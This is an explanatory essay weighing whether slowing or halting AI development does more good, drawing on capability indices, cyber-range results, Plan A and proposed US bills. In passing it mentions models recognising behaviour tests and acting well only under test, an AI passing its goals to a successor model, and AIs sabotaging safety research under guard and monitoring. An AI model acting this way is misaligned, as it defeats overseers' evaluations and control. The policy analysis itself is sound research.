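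METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, has a similar problem. It is the length of software task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

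High scores don't guarantee useful work, either. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although their index scores are almost the same. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular automated test.

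These measures therefore don't support Claim B, that a cut in speed is worth more at a high speed than at a low one. They show that AI is advancing fast, and perhaps faster than before, but they can't show whether slowing from 14 points a year to 7 would prevent more harm than slowing from 7 to zero.

### Harms that come in degrees

Some harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, resemble a collision in that they can be mild or severe and people can recover from them. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent.

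The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the same danger by testing whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start, so a well-defended company might be harder to break into.

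OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded on that network, while GPT-6 Astra always did. Sol scores 161 on Epoch's index and Astra scores 169, a gap of about seven months of progress at the trend rate. This is the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, where a modest slowdown delays a large increase in danger.

If AI had improved half as fast from April onwards, the models that beat the hardest network in December would have arrived around the summer of 2027. How much harm that would have prevented depends on how defenders used the extra months. The National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it had seen, so defenders already knew what to do. The delay would have helped organisations that were adopting those practices, but an organisation that never updates its systems would have suffered the same attack later.

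Suppose that defenders can fix 100 weaknesses a month and that attackers using AI find 150, so the backlog grows by 50 a month. If the attackers' pace is halved to 75, defenders keep up, and stopping the attackers' progress completely would do nothing more for the backlog. If attackers find 400 a month, the backlog still grows after their pace is halved, but by 100 a month instead of 300. Slowing helps most when it brings the attackers' pace below the defenders'. But AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, and if slowing AI holds back both sides equally, the defenders may never catch up.

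A slowdown would also take time to affect attackers. Many of those in the British report used cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access. Open models trail the best ones by some months, so attackers' tools would keep improving for a while after the leading companies slowed down. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Slowing the leading companies in September would have done little about that autumn's attacks.

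### How fast society can absorb AI

In 2023 Cleo Nardo, a writer on AI safety, argued that society can absorb AI only at a limited speed, and that exceeding this limit brings risks without any extra benefit. Prices and wages adjust slowly, students train for three to six years, and many employees change jobs only every five to ten years. Nardo therefore estimated that the economy needs five to ten years to adjust to something like the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 within months, but Nardo argued that it could have waited until between 2028 and 2033 with the same social and economic benefit.

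If this is right, slowing AI has almost no downside, so even a small reduction in harm would justify it. Nardo proposed capping growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at 58 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every 18 months. Under that rule, GPT-4 would have appeared in March 2029.

The claim that faster progress brings no benefit is the weakest part of the argument. As readers objected at the time, companies don't need to adjust to each model separately. Just as countries without landlines went straight to mobile phones, a company that is slow to adopt AI can start with the newest model. Adjusting to GPT-4 might then take no longer than adjusting to its predecessor, and bring larger gains. Some people also benefit long before the whole economy has adjusted, such as programmers, who can use a better model on the day it comes out.

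Nardo's claim that companies change slowly also undermines the argument's warning about jobs. Nardo guesses that the first ChatGPT model would eventually move 10 percent of labour to different work, and GPT-4 another 4 percent. That would be a severe shock if it happened within three months. But Nardo thinks GPT-4 brought no extra benefit because companies take years to replace their staff. If they do, job losses will also arrive over years, however quickly new models appear, and workers will avoid the shock.

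The argument is stronger where harm spreads faster than protection. A criminal can start using a new model the day it is released, while a hospital may need a year to replace its old software and a parliament several years to change a law. Fraud and cyberattacks therefore fit the idea of an absorption limit better than unemployment does. In those cases, slowing AI gives institutions time to catch up, just as slowing climate change gives a species time to adapt when the climate is changing at close to the species' critical rate.

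Nobody has measured the limit, though, and it probably varies between institutions. A bank may be able to adjust within months to a change that would take a school a decade. A cap on computing power is also an indirect way to stay below the limit, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

### The wall, the cliff and the fog

If people permanently lost control of AI, or if it killed everyone, the harm would not come in degrees. Such a danger is more like a cliff than a wall, because slowing down can delay the disaster but doesn't make it less severe.

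Speed sometimes determines whether the car goes over the cliff. A driver may get round a sharp bend safely at 50 but leave the road at 100. AI Impacts describes a similar danger, in which events move too fast for people to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so they lose any meaningful control over what happens. It also gives two counterarguments: AI will probably speed up people's responses as well as the problems, and it is unclear how much the survival of civilisation depends on deliberate steering. If the danger does come from pace, slowing below the critical speed can prevent an irreversible disaster as completely as stopping would.

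The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has compared AI development to racing into a bank of fog that could hide a cliff. If there is a cliff, developers might not see it in time to stop. This is a reason to go slowly that doesn't depend on how severe an impact would be, because a driver who can stop within the distance they can see will be able to stop before reaching a cliff.

The stopping-distance formula, vt + v²/2a, shows how slow that is. Here v is the speed of progress in index points a year, and t is the time people take to recognise a danger and agree to act. That could include a decision by the United States government, an agreement with China and the consent of other countries. Suppose t is one year and a, the rate at which people can then slow progress, is 14 points a year for each year of effort. The table shows how far AI would advance before it stopped.

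| Speed when people see the danger (points a year) | Progress before braking | Progress while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| 14 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |

If people could see a danger 10 points ahead, they could not stop in time at the present speed of 14, but they could at 7.8 or less. The highest safe speed would fall to 4.6 if agreement took two years and rise to 11.1 if it took six months. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows how far ahead people can see. But when agreement is slow, most of the distance goes by before anyone brakes, so reaching agreement faster may do as much good as lowering the speed. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's related worry that if little time separates the first serious warning signs from highly capable AI, the warnings will have less influence on what people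 do.

Slowing down in fog keeps the car from going over the edge only if it brings the car to the highest safe speed or below. Slowing further adds no safety. Because the highest safe speed is unknown, each cut in speed makes it more likely that people can stop, but nobody can say which cut matters most.

Visibility may also be poor and getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. For *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell these two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a behaviour test might behave well only during the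 test.

People know the speed of AI progress better than its current position. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of AI's time horizon changes by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis. But if the estimates of how long people take on the tasks are all too high or all too low, the horizon itself could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than one doubling.

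If there is no warning before the edge, the visible distance is zero and moving at any speed is unsafe. The fog argument then supports stopping before the edge, wherever it is, and slowing helps only if people use the time to see further. Someone who expects clear warning signs a year or two ahead has much more reason to be content with a slowdown.

### What keeps AI moving

A moving car can hit a wall with its engine off because momentum carries it forward, but AI development has no such momentum. It needs constant spending on chips, electricity and salaries, and a company that stopped paying for them would stop making progress almost at once. The danger from existing models would remain. This difference weakens the case for settling for a slowdown, because a complete stop is possible if people can agree on one.

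Unlike a car, AI can speed up its own development. METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Cotra's (2026) summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capability at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as it had before, and AI is probably most of the reason it is still improving at that pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's public report omits most of the evidence its investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

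Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to have this effect. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If each contributes half of the growth and computing power grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that methods improve with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace of improvement then takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that it takes ten times as much. Staff at Anthropic have informally estimated about twelve times.

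The doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress in late 2025 may have another explanation. nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), observes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed once, in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Both jumps could have the same cause, large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. In that case the speed-up would be a one-time increase, after which progress is fast but steady.

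If AI does keep accelerating itself, the case for slowing early is stronger. Suppose the speed of progress doubles during the year people spend reaching agreement. AI then advances 20 points in that year instead of 14, and people have to brake from 28 points a year instead of 14, which takes another 28 points. The stopping distance is 48 points instead of 21. Self-acceleration also makes a slowdown harder to maintain. If speed doubles every year and people halve it once, AI will be advancing as fast as it is today only a year later. People would have to keep braking, or limit how much AI takes part in AI research.

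The wall story has a single driver, but several companies are developing advanced AI, and the danger may come from whichever develops it first. Epoch's scores show how little one company's restraint might achieve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, almost six points more than any other company's model had scored by then. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. If OpenAI had held its model back and Anthropic had carried on unchanged, the top score would have reached that level only about seven weeks later than it did.

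This weakens the case for a company slowing down alone, and it weakens the case for stopping alone even more, because a company that stops gives up its whole position for much the same short delay. One company's restraint can still reduce the harm from its own systems, and it could slow rivals that copy its work. But while a driver who brakes before a wall will hit it more gently, a company that slows down may meet the same danger at the same speed from another company's system.

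## Proposals to slow AI and proposals to stop it

Most proposals for slowing or stopping AI rely on governments to bind every company at once, because one company that holds back achieves little if its rivals carry on. Proponents largely agree that advanced AI could escape human control, but they disagree about how much safety a slower pace would bring and what governments would accept.

### Reasons for slowing

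According to Grace, people who feared in 2022 that AI might kill everyone were mostly trying to make it safe and had dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace thought they applied a double standard, because they took on enormously hard technical problems but treated political ones as hopeless.

Grace pointed out that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists barely pursue genetically modifying human babies, even without an explicit agreement between countries, and China imprisoned someone who tried it. These examples are closer to stopping than to slowing, so they support a halt at least as well as a slowdown. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no large industry was making money from gene-edited babies.

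The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040 Plan A*, in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human minds, keep the AI systems under guard and use them to work out how to make stronger AI safe.

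Plan A is therefore both a slowdown and a pause. Axios reported it as a call to slow everything down, while Semafor described it as a call for a temporary pause.

The proposal does not call for developing AI as slowly as possible, mainly because the agreement might collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also hide some chips and eventually use them to build dangerous AI, and better technology will make such projects easier to hide.

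*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that what people do during a delay matters more than how long it lasts. A five-year delay might reduce the risk more than a ten-year one if researchers spend the five years studying the kind of AI that will later be dangerous, and if companies accept less efficient but safer designs. For example, a company can monitor a model more easily if it reasons in readable text, even though another form of reasoning might take less computing power. Companies that are racing each other can't easily give up that efficiency, but a verified agreement could require all of them to do so.

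### Four ways to set the pace

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a commentator who thinks talk of a speed limit avoids some of the problems of talking about a pause, but raises roughly the same questions about how to do it.

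The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four answers for the United States, from easiest to hardest to enforce.

| Option | Example of a rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They can prepare training data for later and keep making existing models cheaper to run |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Safety research can also make AI more capable |
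| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month | Assessors may judge badly or give in to pressure |

The group would start with a simple rule, perhaps a pause, and move towards the risk cap as governments learn to run it. It prefers the cap because the other rules slow safe and dangerous work alike. If a company catches its AI trying to pass its own goals on to the next model, slowing down probably helps, but withdrawing that model helps more, and a risk cap gives the company a reason to do so.

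Regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, so companies could misuse the share of compute set aside for safety research. Publication is meant to discourage this, because a company that used its share to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start with a share of only 5 percent, small enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it.

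Under a cap of 1 percent a month, three companies that each used their full allowance would together bring the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent in 17 months and 97 percent in ten years. In its example, the group aims for about 40 percent, which it thinks the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. A ten-year slowdown would need a much lower cap. Keeping the total at 10 percent over that period would allow each of the three companies about 0.03 percent a month.

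A government could also slow AI research with controls that it can adjust. It might set a hard limit on the compute that companies use for research, tax research below the limit at a rising rate, and tighten or loosen both as evidence comes in. A fixed six-month pause, by contrast, ends on schedule even if new evidence points to greater danger.

### Reasons for stopping

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no set end date and would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported doing so.

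In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They want a treaty with no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. If they are right, a slowdown that ends with today's methods still in use would only delay human extinction.

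Barnett and Scher (2025) are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they describe what stopping might involve and compare it with other possible futures. In one, governments regulate AI as lightly as they do today. In others, one country takes control of AI development worldwide, or countries hold each other back through sabotage. Barnett and Scher consider the risk acceptable only if countries build an "off switch" for dangerous AI development and then halt that development.

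A halt can leave the AI that people already use available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would end dangerous advances in capability but keep current, safe applications available. The treaty would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, so the halt would be a pause, although perhaps a very long one.

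Plan A and the MIRI treaty both include a stop, and differ mainly on how capable AI should be when the stop begins. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that making superintelligence safe might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. If so, a halt at today's level would have to last longer than any treaty is likely to, whereas millions of AIs doing the research might finish in a decade. But this means giving important work to systems that might sabotage it, so Plan A relies on guards, monitoring and isolated data centres. Someone who expects those measures to fail has good reason to stop earlier.

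### Reasons to wait, or to keep going

Some critics oppose both slowing AI and stopping it. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If the danger is small, a slowdown mostly delays cures and wealth. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the benefits only if they avoid the risks.

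Others think going fast is safer. The arguments Grace collected include the claims that fast work now might make later progress smoother and that safety research is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. The second argument supports going fast and then stopping, rather than going fast throughout.

The philosopher William MacAskill favours slowing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but thinks the case for slowing AI today is unclear. These views are consistent if a month gained during the explosion is worth far more than a month gained now. The AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing the later stages, because the danger is greater then and the available AI is more useful for research.

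Slowing AI too early can do harm. It can use up political support, as Bostrom warned, and a country's companies may lose their lead over rivals. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the chips accumulated under Plan A could make an intelligence explosion about 25 times faster if the agreement broke down in 2033. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the risk depends more on what people know about controlling AI when the explosion starts than on the explosion's speed, and that this knowledge should improve each year.

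These doubts don't rule out preparing to slow down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* recommends being able to restrain AI development when safety requires it, and argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. It adds that supporters should be ready to oppose a particular restraint if it turns out to do more harm than good.

### The bills before Congress

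By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI. None has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could delay a release, but a company might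 keep improving its AI internally while it waited.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or instead limit what goes into development, such as compute. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

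CAISI could use these powers either to slow AI or to stop it. If it can choose any bound, it could allow half the present rate of improvement, or no improvement at all. The draft leaves that decision to a regulator that can respond to evidence, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit requires. But the regulator would need a reliable measure of capability, and the existing measures give conflicting results.

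The draft would also give the government an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office. The Commerce Secretary could use that power almost as soon as the law passed.

Most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If AI kept improving at its recent rate, it would gain 21 points on Epoch's index in that time. Full-speed development also lasts 18 months in Gan's model, so if the law passed at the start of that period, its limits on growth would take effect at the end. Until then, the government could order a stop in an emergency but could not use most of the bill's tools for a gradual slowdown.

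### What each proposal is worth

Claim C, that slowing a process is worth more than stopping it, can be true when an attempt to stop it is less likely to succeed. With AI, the proposal that would do the most good may also be the least likely to be adopted. Suppose a slowdown has a 30 percent chance of adoption and would lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. Its expected value is 0.30 × 15, or 4.5 points. If a halt has a 5 percent chance of adoption and would lower the chance of catastrophe by 60 points, its expected value is 0.05 × 60, or 3 points. The slowdown is then the better proposal, even though the halt would do four times as much good if governments adopted it.

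The numbers are invented, and small changes reverse the order.

| Change | Value of the slowdown | Value of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points | 3.0 points |
| The halt's chance of adoption is 8%, not 5% | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| The slowdown's chance of adoption is 18%, not 30% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| The slowdown lowers the risk by 9 points, not 15 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Half of all halts collapse and achieve nothing | 4.5 | 1.5 |

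A calculation like this can't settle a close case, because nobody can reliably tell a 5 percent chance of an unprecedented treaty from an 8 percent chance, but it does show where people disagree. Two people could agree on each proposal's chance of adoption and still prefer different proposals because they disagree about how much risk a slowdown would remove. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view might think that a slowdown would lower the risk by only 1 point. Its expected benefit would then be 0.3 points, and the halt would be better if its chance of adoption were above half a percent. Someone who thinks that a careful slowdown would remove 50 points of risk would prefer it unless the halt had at least a 25 percent chance.

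*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one author's estimates of the chance of a great future: 20 percent without a slowdown, 50 percent with ten years of crude limits on compute, and 95 percent with ten years of Plan A, carried out well. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview, report that Kokotajlo is less optimistic and sees about a 15 percent risk of catastrophe even under Plan A. They also report that the people who wrote the plan give it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

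Multiplying the 75-point gain by that range makes Plan A worth between 3.75 and 15 points. The crude slowdown gains only 30 points, so it would need a 12.5 to 50 percent chance of adoption to be worth as much. The same trade-off between benefit and likelihood therefore applies to two kinds of slowdown, and how well governments run a policy may matter more than whether they call it a slowdown.

For a person choosing what to campaign for, a proposal's chance of success matters less than how much the campaign would raise it. If a year of work raises the slowdown's chance from 30 to 31 percent, it adds 0.15 points. If the same work raises the halt's chance from 5 to 5.5 percent, it adds 0.3 points. The halt would then be the better choice, even though it is worth less by the original calculation.

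### When one proposal changes the other's chances

The comparison also assumes that the two proposals don't affect each other, but a slowdown may prepare the way for a halt. If one in five slowdowns led to a halt, and so removed 60 points of risk instead of 15, the slowdown's expected value would rise from 4.5 to 7.2 points. But a slowdown could also replace a halt, if politicians who adopted it felt they had done enough. If merely proposing a slowdown ended an existing 5 percent chance of a halt, the proposal's net value would fall from 4.5 to 1.5 points.

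Which of these happens may depend on what the slowdown puts in place. Inspectors, a register of chips and a tested power to stop training would be useful for a halt, while a company's promise to delay a release would contribute almost nothing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that even people who think superintelligence can never be safe might allow some further progress, to gather better evidence of the danger and then move to a more stable halt.

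Demanding a halt may also raise the slowdown's chance of adoption by making it look moderate, or lower that chance by driving away politicians who would have supported a slowdown. If neither effect occurred, and a halt replaced the slowdown whenever both succeeded, pursuing both would be worth about 7.3 points. Adding the demand for a halt would do harm only if it cut the slowdown's chance of adoption from 30 percent to below 10.5 percent.

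### If a rival carries on

The most common objection to slowing or stopping is that a less careful rival will take the lead. Suppose that one country leads another by nine months and both advance at the same speed. If the leader halves its speed, the rival catches up after 18 months, during which the leader makes nine months' worth of progress at its original speed. If the leader stops, the rival catches up after nine months, and the leader makes no progress in that time. In both cases, the most advanced AI in the world is then nine months behind where it would otherwise have been.

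A leader acting alone can gain only as much delay as its lead allows, whether it slows or stops. Slowing spreads that delay over a range of capability levels, while stopping concentrates it at one level.

The rival might slow down as well. The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would hold back Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If the rival was delayed half as long as the leader, the nine-month lead would allow 18 months of delay, again whether the leader slowed or stopped. Another way to gain time is to widen the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 for denying China advanced chips and using the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. But holding China back could make it harder to negotiate a slowdown with it later.

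Gaining many years requires an agreement. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's authors think China might accept one, partly because it is behind and enforced parity would improve its position. The belief that justifies a halt also reduces the incentive to race. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own people gains nothing by building it first, though one that puts the risk at 10 percent might take the chance. The objection is therefore strongest when governments consider the danger serious but unlikely.

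One Plan A author estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, and another considers this risk a reason to prefer Plan A to shutting AI development down. If the risk stayed constant, an agreement would have a 25 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 3 percent chance of lasting 50, which is a serious problem for a halt that needs many decades. But the estimate is for a slowdown. If a halt had stopped the growth of computing power, the race that followed its collapse might be less dangerous.

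### Who bears the limits

Another objection in Grace's list is that pressure for restraint works best on careful companies, so it lets reckless ones take the lead. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but a much weaker one against a law that covers every large developer. Companies outside the law's reach would still gain an advantage, though.

A risk cap could give safer companies a competitive advantage. Suppose that at full speed one company would create a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe per month and another would create 2 percent. Under a 1 percent cap, the first could continue at full speed, while the second would have to halve its risk. But this depends on accurate and independent assessment, and the AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could misuse assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute leaves less room for favouritism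 because it applies equally to every company.

### Checking a limit and checking a ban

A ban on training more capable AI models is simpler to verify than a partial limit, because any such training is a violation. Under a partial limit, inspectors have to establish how capable each model is, what the company is using it for or how dangerous it might become. This is why the AI Futures Project considers a full pause the easiest of its options to enforce.

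Partial limits also leave more to argue about. *AI 2040* gives the example of a method that lets AI keep learning after its release. The method would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks done before release, since the model could change afterwards. In the example, Chinese regulators consider the method safe enough, while American regulators find it alarming. Each side could honestly believe it was keeping to the agreement. Under a ban on all new methods, neither side could use it.

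Supporters of partial limits reply that some are easy to measure. Auditors inside a company can check what share of its compute serves customers, and they don't have to judge how capable its models are to do so. Openness could help with limits that are harder to measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would require companies to publish their model designs and training methods so that outsiders and foreign governments could look for violations. But a secret project could use the published methods too.

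Hidden chips are no easier to check for under a ban than under Plan A. Inspectors have to find nearly all of them under either policy, and Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent. Hidden chips could also be more valuable under a ban, because a secret project would only need to pass the level at which everyone else had stopped. Under Plan A, it would have to catch up with legal AI that keeps improving.

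A slowdown that lets countries keep building chips makes inspection harder each year. If a secret project becomes dangerous when it has 100,000 chips, inspectors have to account for 99 percent of the world's chips to rule one out when there are 10 million, and 99.9 percent when there are 100 million. A halt that also stopped chip production would keep the number of chips to track from growing, though inspection could still get harder if better methods let a secret project become dangerous with fewer chips.

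The technology for checking activity inside foreign data centres is not ready for either policy. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one or two years to prepare. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that CAISI and industry build and test it together. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could immediately impose limits on its own companies, with auditors and whistleblower protections, and later extend those limits through an international agreement.
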